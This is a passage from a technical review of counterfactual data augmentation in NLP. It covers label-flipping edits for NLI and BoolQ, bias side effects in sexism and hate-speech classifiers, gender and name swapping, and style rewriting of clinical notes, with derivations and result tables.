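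When Khashabi and colleagues fixed the number of questions at 3,700, the size of the groups made no difference on two of their three test sets. An edited question therefore helped about as much as a new one, and edits had an advantage only because the same budget could buy more of them. This advantage appeared once r, the cost of an edit relative to a new question, fell to about 0.6. The paper reports the gain at that ratio as 3–5% in one place, and elsewhere as 9% on edited questions and 4.5% on questions from another data set.

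They paid 20 cents per edited question. They did not know what the original BoolQ questions had cost and assumed 60 cents each, which gives a cost ratio of 0.33. If a new question had cost 30 cents, the ratio would have been 0.67, and most of the advantage would have disappeared.

The paper also compares RoBERTa models trained on the full sets, which are nearly equal in size (9,427 training questions in BoolQ and 9,727 in the edited set).

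| Training data | Ordinary BoolQ questions | Workers' edits | Researchers' edits | Questions from MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1% | 68.7% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| Edited set | 78.6% | 78.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Both | 85.5% | 81.1% | 76.4% | 78.8% |
| Always the more common answer | 62.2% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 63.4% |

Training on the edited set helped on MultiRC, another reading test, and on questions that the same pool of workers had edited, but not on questions that researchers had edited independently. Part of the gain on the workers' edits comes from how they were collected, because the workers had looked for questions that were difficult for a model trained on BoolQ. The combined set did best on everything except ordinary BoolQ questions, but it is twice as large.

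### How long an edit takes

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tested whether editing text takes less time than writing it from scratch, using a task similar to counterfactual editing. Professional annotators read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each NLI label. In the basic version, they started with empty text boxes. In two other versions, the boxes already held either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence, which the annotators could edit. The researchers expected editing to save time, but the annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per premise in every version.

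This suggests that r is close to 1 for NLI, which is too high for edits to be worthwhile according to Khashabi and colleagues' figures. However, the annotators were not changing the label of an existing example, and doing that might take more or less time. The ratio also depends on the task, and is probably above 1 for ordinary film reviews because they only need a label.

Bowman and colleagues also found that data with fewer shortcuts can be worse for training. A model given only the hypotheses was right 57.9% of the time when annotators had written them from scratch, but only 40.4% of the time when they had edited a copy of the premise. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The researchers trained RoBERTa on each set of 8,500 pairs before training it on eight other language tasks. Its average score on those tasks was 72.2 with the pairs written from scratch, 69.6 with the edited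 pairs, and 67.3 without any NLI training. The ranking was the same for XLNet, but the two sets of pairs were only 0.7 points apart. The researchers suspect that people write more varied sentences when they start from scratch, and that this outweighs the harm from shortcuts.

### The equal-size test in natural language inference

Kaushik and colleagues had not tested their NLI models on data from another source. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran such a test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa separately on the augmented set of 8,300 pairs, on each of five samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 original pairs that workers had edited. They ran each training 20 times with randomly chosen settings and tested the models on 20,000 pairs from MultiNLI (MNLI), whose premises come from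 ten kinds of text.

Models trained on the augmented data did no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, though they did better than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The pattern was similar on most of the researchers' diagnostic tests. The clearest exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The addition leaves the right label unchanged but introduces a "not", and negation is associated with contradiction in SNLI. On this test, models trained on the originals plus more than 6,000 edited pairs did worse than models trained on the originals alone.

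Huang and colleagues also counted the distinct word sequences in each training set.

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 augmented pairs | 1,700 originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The augmented set has about 70% as many distinct sequences of two to four words as the ordinary set, because a minimal edit repeats most of its original. It has roughly twice as many distinct four-word sequences as the originals alone, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this variety may be why the augmented set beat the originals. They did not test this by varying the number of sequences separately. If they are right, the edits helped in the same way as any other new text, and ordinary pairs supplied more new text.

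### When editors change only some of what matters

Kaushik and colleagues' regression had a single causal feature, which the editor changed completely. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analysed the case with several robust features, where editors change only some of them.

In their model the label y is 1 or −1, equally often. Some features are robust and others spurious, and each feature is normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label. Because the predictor is linear, we can combine each group of features into one score: A for the robust features that editors change, B for the robust features they leave alone, and S for the spurious features. With the variances and total signal that Joshi and He assume, the scores are independent once the label is known, and have these means and variances:

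A: mean a·y, variance a
B: mean (1 − a)·y, variance 1 − a
S: mean y, variance 1

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the robust signal that lies in the edited features. (In the original notation it is the squared norm of those features' mean.)

Each score already weights its features by how informative they are, so the best linear predictor simply adds up the scores that are useful and rescales the total. If a total T has mean t·y and variance t, its least-squares weight is the average of T·y divided by the average of T², or t/(t + t²) = 1/(1 + t). In ordinary data all three scores are useful and t = 2, so the prediction is

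(A + B + S)/3

An ideal edit moves A and B from values typical of one label to values typical of the other, and leaves S alone. Every value of S then occurs once with each label, so S no longer predicts the label. The useful total is A + B, with t = 1, and the prediction becomes

(A + B)/2

This is the robust predictor, the best one that ignores S.

But if they change only A, every value of B also occurs once with each label. Nothing in the augmented data distinguishes B from S, and the prediction uses neither:

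A/(1 + a)

Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. An editor changes the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" from entailment to contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". Because "two" appears in both versions, it doesn't help predict the label. A model trained on such pairs can learn to rely on the verb and ignore the number, so it may miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

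### How much of the signal must editors change?

Joshi and He then ask when partial edits are worse than no edits. They measure a predictor's error as its average squared difference from the robust predictor, on test data in which S has mean 0 and no relation to the label. The predictor trained on ordinary data differs from the robust predictor by (A + B)/6 − S/3. The average of (A + B)² is 2 and the average of S² is 1, so its error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6.

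With partial edits, the difference is (A + B)/2 − A/(1 + a). The average of A² is a + a², and the average of A·B is a(1 − a). Squaring the difference and averaging gives

1/2 − 2a/(1 + a) + a/(1 + a) = (1 − a)/(2(1 + a))

This equals 1/6 when a = 0.5, so partial edits are worse than no edits if they cover less than half of the robust signal, and better if they cover more.

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a different threshold, about 0.767, because a step in the paper's appendix sets the average of A·B to zero. The two scores are independent once the label is known, but both depend on the label, so they are associated overall. Ignoring this association changes the middle term from 2a/(1 + a) to a, and makes partial edits look worse than they are.

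| Error | a = 0.3 | a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Partial edits, calculated directly | 0.269 | 0.125 |
| Partial edits, formula in the appendix | 0.431 | 0.275 |

At a = 0.3, both calculations show that the edits do harm. At a = 0.6, the edits help, although the appendix's formula implies that they do harm. The qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction, but in a narrower range of cases.

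The same model also gives each predictor's accuracy, which depends on what happens to the spurious features in the test data.

| Training data | S as in training | S unrelated to the label | S reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Partial edits, a = 0.3 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Partial edits, a = 0.6 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Complete edits | 84% | 84% | 84% |

When S is unrelated to the label in the test set, partial edits again overtake ordinary data at a = 0.5. Even poor edits help if the spurious relation reverses, but if it stays the same, even complete edits reduce accuracy. The comparison with ordinary data therefore depends on both the test set and the quality of the edits. These results assume unlimited data, so they leave out the loss of variety that Huang and colleagues measured.

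### Seen and unseen kinds of edit

To look for the same effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the human NLI edits by type, such as replacing a word or inserting one. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edited versions of a single type, and compared the result with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy on test sets of originals and edits of each type, averaged over five samples of training data.

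| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 69.1% | 66.8% | 63.6% |
| Word replaced | 81.8% | 74.0% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Words inserted | 71.1% | 79.0% | 71.7% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 68.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.2% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 70.4% |

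Training on word replacements raised accuracy by 6.7 points on other word replacements, but by only 1.1 to 3.4 points on the other types. Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions and also on deletions, probably because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. It lowered accuracy on every other type, including by 9 points on negation. Training on phrase replacements raised accuracy on every type, perhaps because the category is so broad.

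The edits look better in these averages than in the single sample of training data that Joshi and He mainly discuss. In that sample, training on word replacements reduced accuracy on all five other types. There is therefore fairly good evidence that edits help most with changes of the same type, but the evidence that they make a model worse at other changes comes mainly from insertions.

Mixing in ordinary data can limit the harm from training on one type of edit. When 700 of 7,000 NLI training examples were edits of a single type, accuracy over all types combined rose from 71.4% to about 73%, whichever type was used. A BoolQ experiment replaced 683 of 9,427 training questions with edited material. Word and phrase substitutions improved accuracy on every type of edit tested, but negation edits reduced it slightly on two types.

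The test sets in these experiments consist of edited examples and their originals, which favours models trained on edits. Joshi and He therefore also tested on MNLI. With the training set fixed at 1,400 pairs, accuracy rose as they included more types of edit, as the linear model would predict. But when they enlarged the training set, edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary pairs kept improving the model while the benefit of the edits levelled off. They suspect that workers kept making the same few kinds of change. For yes/no questions, adding edited data even reduced performance on MultiRC.

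The results also depended on the model. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% after training on the augmented data and 59.7% after training on as many ordinary pairs, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with the augmented data and 73.8% with the ordinary pairs. A stronger model may already learn from ordinary examples what the edits were meant to teach it. If so, label-flipping edits should help current models even less, but results from two models released in 2018 and 2019 are weak evidence for that.

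### Shortcuts that editors introduce

The workers who edited the NLI pairs were supposed to leave spurious features alone, but adding "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Joshi and He counted the hypotheses that contained "no", "not" or "n't". Most of these hypotheses were contradictions in the original data, and the share was even larger in the edited data.

RoBERTa's accuracy on the test with "and false is not true" was 49.6% after training on augmented data and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs. On MNLI pairs with a negated hypothesis that was not a contradiction, its accuracy was 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively. These results fit Huang and colleagues' finding and support their guess about its cause.

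The edits also strengthened the association between entailment and hypotheses that reuse the premise's words. It is unclear whether this did further harm. On a challenge set designed to expose this shortcut, models scored below 10% with or without edited training data.

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, annotators who edited a copy of the premise almost eliminated the association between negation and contradiction, so editing does not always strengthen this shortcut. The annotators were professionals who received regular feedback, including warnings against systematic patterns, and they wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels from the same starting text. Either difference might explain the better result.

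### Sexism and hate speech

The same problem has more serious consequences in content moderation. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained classifiers for sentiment, sexism and hate speech. They kept the size of each training set fixed and replaced some of the ordinary data with human-edited examples. The table shows BERT's macro F1 scores on data from the training source and from a new source. Macro F1 combines false alarms and missed cases for each class, then averages the two classes. A perfect score is 1.

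| | Training source, ordinary data | Training source, with edits | New source, ordinary data | New source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The edits lowered every score on the training source and raised every score on the new source. Logistic regression, which here used only word frequencies, showed the same pattern, and its sentiment score on the new source rose from 0.58 to 0.74. These equal-size comparisons favour edited data, so the negative results for NLI do not extend to every task.

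But the gains for sexism came partly from models learning to treat gendered words as signs of sexism, although people also use these words to talk about women without being sexist, or to report sexism. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gendered word, and all of them turned sexist text into non-sexist text, so gendered words became better predictors of sexism in the augmented data. For example, one editor changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport", which made the sentence non-sexist by removing the reference to women.

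*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) measured the side effects. The tests used tweets that mention gender or another identity, and HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases that includes many harmless uses of such words. For sexism, they used only the HateCheck cases about women. The table gives BERT's error rates, first for ordinary training data and then for the same amount of data with edits.

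| | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |

In three of the four comparisons, training on edits made BERT flag more harmless posts and miss fewer harmful ones. Some of this may be because the models trained on edits flagged more posts of every kind, since the researchers did not compare models at equal rates of flagging. A platform that replaced its classifier because of the better overall score might still remove more posts by people describing abuse they had suffered.

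Hate speech was the exception, as training on the edits reduced both kinds of error on HateCheck. The hate-speech edits were more varied, with about 55% changing an emotional word and only 23% an identity term. This may have taught BERT to consider what a post expresses about a group as well as which group it names. For example, it correctly accepted "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the model trained on ordinary data had flagged. Training hate-speech models only on edits of identity terms increased false alarms, while training on an equal mixture of edit types reduced them without lowering the overall score.

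### Why sentiment and natural language inference differ

The choice of model does not fully explain the difference between the tasks. BERT gained at most half a point from edits on NLI, but Kaushik and colleagues found that it gained several points on sentiment in new domains.

Joshi and He's model suggests that sentiment editors change more of what determines the label than NLI editors do. Sen and colleagues found that editors changed a positive or negative word in 98% of the edited film reviews and a negation in 75%, often in several places in the same review. Such words also express sentiment in tweets and restaurant reviews. In an NLI pair, the label can depend on almost any word in either sentence, and a minimal edit usually changes one of them. Sentiment edits are far from complete, since two workers editing the same review often changed different words, but they may well cover enough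 for partial edits to be useful.

The NLI set also loses more variety than the film reviews, because only a fifth of its examples are originals, compared with half of the reviews. A low share of originals does not always do much harm, since Khashabi and colleagues lost little by using groups of four questions, but it may matter more when the edits are repetitive.

The results also depend on the choice of test. MNLI covers new kinds of text, but workers wrote its hypotheses under much the same instructions as those in SNLI, so shortcuts that work on SNLI can also work on MNLI. Bowman and colleagues trained a model on only the hypotheses in their basic data set, and it still labelled 52.2% of MNLI pairs correctly. A model that has learned to ignore such shortcuts is therefore at a disadvantage on MNLI, like the robust predictor when S stays as it was in training. This disadvantage can't fully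 explain the results, because the edits also brought no clear advantage on most of the diagnostic tests.

None of these experiments varied coverage, variety and the test set separately, so they don't show how much each contributed. The evidence for coverage is the most direct, because adding types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI with the same number of training examples. This gave later researchers a reason to use language models to produce more varied edits.

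### Edits as tests

Huang and colleagues concluded that there was "no obvious value" in paying workers for edited training data under the methods of the time, but still recommended edits for testing. They pointed to Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, which are edited test examples from ten data sets. The BERT model that lost about 10 points on edited film reviews was one of the better performers. The score of a model that answers reading questions involving arithmetic and the order of events fell from 79.9 to 54.2 out of 100.

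Gardner and colleagues also counted how often a model got an original and all its edited versions right. One task was to decide whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. The model was right on 76.4% of the original examples and 61.1% of the edited ones, but it got every version right in only 30.1% of groups. Another task was to work out which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks, while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demanding. A parser that scores above 95% on a standard test of grammatical analysis got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. It had apparently learned which word "with" usually attaches to and made little use of the rest of the phrase.

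For most of the data sets, an edit took the researchers 1 to 3 minutes, so 1,000 edits took between 17 and 50 hours. That time is easier to justify for a test set, which can be small and which many groups can reuse, than for training data that has to be weighed against ordinary examples. Incomplete edits also do less damage in a test set. If the edits change verbs but not numbers, a model trained on them can learn to ignore numbers, while a test set made from them only fails to cover numbers.

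Human scores also fell on some of the edited examples, from 95.2 to 88.4 on a task about who or what a phrase refers to, so part of a model's drop may reflect harder questions. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong about cases close to a test example but not that it is right, because the editors try only a few of the possible changes.

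## Changing an irrelevant attribute and keeping the label, 2018 to 2025

Edits that change an attribute and keep the label can be much simpler to make than edits that change the label. If the attribute is gender, a program can swap "he" and "she" using a list of word pairs. Later work extended the idea to attributes that no word list can capture, such as a doctor's writing style.

### Swapping gendered words

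In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied coreference resolution, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. A system scores each pair of expressions, and in "The doctor ran because he is late" it should link "the doctor" and "he". Lu and colleagues measured how much the score for this pair differed when "she" replaced "he". They averaged the difference over 20 sentences for each occupation, then averaged the absolute values of those results over all occupations. An unbiased system would get zero.

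To reduce the bias, they added a copy of every training text with words such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress" swapped. They kept the label, which here records which expressions belong together. They did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person, since that would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". They used grammatical information to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

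| | Bias, ordinary training | Bias, with swaps | F1, ordinary training | F1, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 3.00 | 1.03 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| Second system | 2.95 | 0.93 | 69.1 | 69.0 |

The swaps removed about two thirds of the bias and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary text. Lu and colleagues also trained a small language model, which predicts the next word, and compared how likely it was to continue "He is a" and "She is a" with each occupation. In this model, the careful swaps reduced the bias by 46%, but swapping every gendered word, including those that referred to named people, reduced it by 85%. During ordinary training, the bias grew as the model's errors fell, which is expected if gender helps predict occupations in the training text.

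The tests changed the same pronouns that the training copies changed, so they measured the effect where it was likely to be largest.

### Swapping names

The exception for named people can even strengthen a stereotype. Suppose that "executive" occurs in 80 sentences with "he", all about named men, and in 20 with "she", all about unnamed women. The copies leave the 80 sentences unchanged and replace "she" with "he" in the other 20, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 4:1 in the original data to 9:1 in the combined data.

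Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, therefore swapped first names too. They took the 2,500 most common male and female names from American social security records and paired each male name with a female name that was about as common and indicated gender about as strongly. Matching on frequency alone might pair John with Taylor, which both men and women use, so the swap would often fail to change the gender. Matching on strength of gender association alone might pair James with the much rarer Sybil. Sybil would then appear mostly in sentences that had been about James and become a new sign of a male context.

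They also replaced texts instead of duplicating them, swapping each document with probability one half. Duplication makes nearly every word count an even number, which is unlike natural text, and it doubles the amount of training.

The researchers trained word embeddings on the resulting texts, which came from news articles (Gigaword) and Wikipedia. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar contexts get similar numbers. The table shows how much more closely male words were associated with maths or science than with the arts, relative to female words. Zero means no difference between male and female words.

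| | Maths, news | Science, news | Maths, Wikipedia | Science, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| All gendered words | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Except for named people | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Names swapped too | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| Names swapped, no duplication | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

Swapping names made a large difference in the news articles but a smaller one in Wikipedia, where a clear association remained.

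Hall Maudslay and colleagues also looked for indirect bias, an association between two words such as "football" and "business" that exists because both tend to occur with male words. They measured how cleanly the 1,000 most gendered words still separated into a male and a female cluster. Swapping names without duplication reduced this separation by 58% for the news articles and 39% for Wikipedia. But a classifier could still identify the gender a word had been associated with 88.9% of the time on Wikipedia, so much of the gender information remained. Some of it may be legitimate, since engineers and cars are connected in a way that doesn't depend on gender.

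A competing method removes the direction in the embedding that separates male from female words. It reduced direct bias slightly more, but it also damaged analogies that should remain, such as "boy" is to "girl" as "nephew" is to "niece". On the news articles, its best version got 27.1% of these analogies wrong, compared with 9.3% for the untreated embedding.

Name swaps may also reduce accuracy. *Counter-GAP* (2023) found that they reduced gender bias in coreference systems more than swaps that relied on anonymised names did, but lowered all four systems' scores on a standard data set.

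### Where word lists fail

A list of word pairs can contain mistakes. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a word for men. Other words have no counterpart. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats an example in which a swap produces a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. Strict pairs also leave out people who are neither male nor female. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) partly addresses this by adding sentences with singular "they" to the training data of grammar-correction programs.

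These problems persisted in 2025. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), human reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen sentences for grammatical and factual correctness, and plain gender swaps scored only 40%. More selective swaps did better, but for age and religion, correct swaps were possible in only a limited number of complex real-world sentences.

In many languages, swapping one word can make the rest of the sentence ungrammatical. To make the Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) about a woman, one must change the article and both adjectives as well as the noun, giving "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) automated this in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*. Their program analyses the sentence's grammar, changes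 the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change, and produces the new forms.

The third step uses a probability model over the grammatical tags m of all the words in the sentence:

P(m) ∝ Π φ(m_i) · ψ(m_i, m_j)

The product runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a noun and its adjective. The factor ψ is high when the two tags agree. The factor φ is larger for a word's old tag than for any other, so the program changes a word only when agreement requires it.

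The researchers checked the program on 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. It chose the right word form about 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. But it found only about 74% of the Spanish words whose gender had to change, and about 62% of the Hebrew ones. In a phrase such as "an engineer and a writer", it often changed only the first noun, because it could not detect that both nouns referred to the same person.

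These imperfect sentences were still useful for training. Zmigrod and colleagues compared how likely a language model was to start a sentence with the masculine and feminine forms of phrases such as "the good engineer". Augmentation reduced the imbalance by a factor of 2.5 on average across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, with no loss of grammaticality by their measure.

### Rewriting a note in another style

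Gendered words are easy to find, but the differences between a hospital's notes are harder to list because each doctor or nurse has their own style. Suppose that caregiver A writes 45 notes on sick patients and 5 on healthy ones, while caregiver B writes 5 on sick patients and 45 on healthy ones. A model that uses only the style can predict illness correctly 90% of the time, but it would be useless at a hospital with other staff.

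Now suppose we rewrite every note in the other caregiver's style, keep its label, and add the copies to the originals.

| Notes | A's style, sick | A's style, healthy | B's style, sick | B's style, healthy | Accuracy from style alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| With perfect rewrites | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| With one rewrite in five unchanged in style | 58 | 42 | 42 | 58 | 58% |

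In the last row, A's 58 notes on sick patients consist of the 45 originals, 9 failed rewrites of those originals, and 4 successful rewrites of B's notes. In general, if style alone predicts the label with accuracy p, and a share f of the rewrites keep the old style, its accuracy in the combined set is

1/2 + f · (p − 1/2)

This assumes that failures are equally common for all kinds of note. Rewrites can therefore be far from perfect and still remove most of a spurious association, as long as they don't introduce a new one.

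Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, developed this idea for real clinical notes. In their causal graph, the patient's condition Y affects X\*, the medical content of the note. The content and the caregiver C together produce the text X:

Y → X\* → X ← C

C and Y are associated because hospitals send certain patients to certain caregivers. This is what Veitch and colleagues call an anti-causal structure. The data at any hospital follow

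P(X | X\*, C) · P(X\* | Y) · P(Y) · P(C | Y)

and only the last factor, which describes who treats whom, may differ between hospitals. Feder and colleagues also assume that the text contains enough information to recover X\* exactly. Under these assumptions, they prove that the best classifier for a hospital that assigns caregivers at random uses only X\*. Its accuracy is the same at every hospital in the family, and no other classifier has a higher accuracy at its worst hospital.

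Since no such hospital supplied the data, they train on what they call the counterfactually augmented risk. With N notes, K caregivers, and an estimate x̂_i(c) of what caregiver c would have written about patient i, it is

R_aug(h) = (1/NK) · Σ_i Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂_i(c)), y_i)

where ℓ is the error of classifier h on one note. Every patient now has one note in each style. If the estimates are exact, the expected value of R_aug equals the classifier's error at the hospital with random assignment.

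### What a rewrite needs to know

A language model given only a caregiver's notes may fail to separate the caregiver's writing style from the kind of patients they treat. Feder and colleagues describe a caregiver who usually sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A model asked to rewrite a colleague's note in this style might add a false high reading for a patient whose blood pressure is normal. The rewritten note would keep the label of a healthy patient even though its text describes a sick one.

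Their remedy is to give the model other information about the patient, such as vital signs, medication and laboratory results. They call this information M and assume strong ignorability, which has two parts. Among patients with the same M, the notes that each caregiver would write must be unrelated to which caregiver the patient actually had. And for each value of M, there must be notes by every caregiver. Then

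P(X(c)) = Σ_m P(X | C = c, M = m) · P(M = m)

This is the back-door adjustment formula again, with a text as the outcome instead of a death. As in the example of the hospital with 1,000 patients, no test on the records can confirm that M includes every variable the adjustment needs. M is needed only to make the training examples, so the trained classifier can work from the note alone.

Few notes will share exactly the same M and caregiver, so the researchers change the patient's own note instead of using this formula to draw whole notes. They do this in one of two ways.

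One version matches patients before rewriting a note in B's style. The program finds notes that B wrote about similar patients and prompts a language model to rewrite the original in the style of those notes. It therefore uses B's notes about patients with high blood pressure as examples only when rewriting notes about other patients with high blood pressure.

The other version borrows difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It works with embeddings of whole notes and uses an earlier note about the same patient. Suppose patient 1 has a progress note with the embedding (2, 1), and caregiver A wrote the later discharge summary. Patient 2 had similar medication and test results and the same first caregiver, but B wrote the discharge summary. If patient 2's embedding changed from (3, 1) to (4, 5), the difference is (1, 4). Adding this to the embedding of patient 1's progress note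 gives (3, 5), the estimated embedding of the summary that B would have written for patient 1.

This relies on the change being the same for both patients. But the change between the two notes reflects both B's style and what happened to patient 2 between them. If patient 2 recovered and patient 1 did not, the estimate for patient 1 would wrongly include a recovery. The researchers reduce this risk by matching on the label and the medical records.

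### Rewriting or reweighting

There is a simpler way to break the association between caregiver and illness, which is to count the rare combinations more heavily. Each note gets the weight

w = P(y) · P(c) / P(y, c)

In the example, each of the 90 common notes gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or 0.56, and each of the 10 rare ones gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. Style then no longer predicts illness, and nobody has to write new notes. But the 10 rare notes carry half the total weight, so their chance features have a large influence. The average squared weight, d, is 2.78, so the 100 weighted notes estimate an average about as precisely as 100/2.78, or roughly 36, unweighted ones.

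Feder and colleagues compare upper limits on a classifier's error at the hospital with random assignment. Leaving out a term that shrinks faster as N grows, these are

reweighting: weighted training error + √(2d · log(1/δ) / N)
augmentation: training error on the augmented data + √(log(1/δ) / N) + D + λ

Each limit may fail with a small probability, δ. D is the average distance between the generated texts and the true counterfactual ones, and λ is a further penalty that disappears when the rewrites are exact. (The formula for d printed in the paper averages the inverse of the weights and would give 1.64 here, but the error of a weighted average depends on the squared weights.)

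Reweighting therefore needs more data when the spurious association is strong. Its limit improves as the data grow, though, while D remains no matter how many notes there are. The rare notes matter for augmentation too. If the program matches on diagnosis, A's 5 notes on healthy patients are the only examples it can use to rewrite B's 45.

Simulations with eight artificial caregivers showed this trade-off. With 600 training examples and a strong spurious association, augmentation outperformed reweighting even when the edits moved the spurious features only about a fifth of the way to their correct values. With more data, reweighting improved faster and eventually outperformed augmentation with these poor edits. Augmentation reached at most 84.9% accuracy in that experiment, using edits that moved the features about 30% of the way, compared with 93.4% for a classifier given only the real features.

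### Tests at other hospitals and on restaurant reviews

For the clinical tests, Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on notes from a Boston hospital and tested them on notes from other institutions. The Boston notes came from MIMIC-III, a database with more than 2 million notes by about 3,500 caregivers. One task was to identify medical conditions in the text. Compared with ordinary training, rewrites by difference-in-differences raised precision (the share of the classifier's findings that were right) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of conditions it found) by more than 8. They also did better than reweighting, invariant risk minimisation, group DRO and an MMD penalty like Veitch and colleagues'. The methods ranked similarly on another task, dividing notes into sections without their headings.

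A third task was to find personal information left in the notes after someone had removed names, dates and addresses. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five runs.

| | Boston hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Reweighting with an MMD penalty | 79.8 | 69.6 |
| Extra examples from a language model, without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 |
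| Rewrites by difference-in-differences | 79.7 | 71.9 |

The unmatched examples helped most at the original hospital and made no difference at the others. This suggests that the rewrites help because of how the researchers constructed them, not just because they add more text. But reweighting achieved more than half of the gain without generating any text. Hospitals also differ in more than their caregivers' styles, so the tests don't show exactly which differences the rewrites helped with.

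The researchers also tested the matching method in a more controlled setting, using restaurant reviews. They selected reviews so that whether a reviewer mentioned the food had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall rating. They then asked GPT-4 to rewrite each review as a more or less concise reviewer would have written it, using matched reviews as examples. The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts.

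| | Original reviews | With the spurious association | Generated reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85% | 64% | 0 |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% | 0 |
| Rewrites in the style of a random review | 80% | 62% | 1,000 |
| Rewrites matched on ratings only | 84% | 70% | 926 |
| Matched rewrites that change the mention of food | 84% | 75% | 2,537 |

Random rewrites made results worse, and targeting the known spurious feature worked best. But the best method used more than twice as many generated reviews as the other methods, so its 5-point lead over ordinary matching may be partly due to the extra reviews.

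The paper illustrates the rewriting of notes with an invented patient because real notes could not be published. GPT-4 wrote a discharge summary for a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension, then rewrote it in a plainer style. The second version omits the hypertension. If the task were to detect hypertension, the rewritten note would keep a label that its text no longer supported. The main clinical results used embeddings instead of written notes, but the same kind of loss could occur there, and no one could find it by reading the embeddings.

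### When the editor guesses the context

Even flawless rewriting can leave a model dependent on the irrelevant attribute if the editor considers only one explanation of the original text. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, call such an editor, human or program, a context-guessing machine. Their example is a model that should predict whether a review is helpful from its content, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product.

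Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic and write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like. Half the reviewers of each type like the product.

An editor who sees a positive review will guess that its author liked the product, which is true 90% of the time, and will write a negative counterfactual copy in which the author disliked it. But if the author was sarcastic and disliked the product, they would have written a neutral review if they had liked it. The editor never writes that neutral copy, so no training example teaches the model to treat positive and neutral reviews alike.

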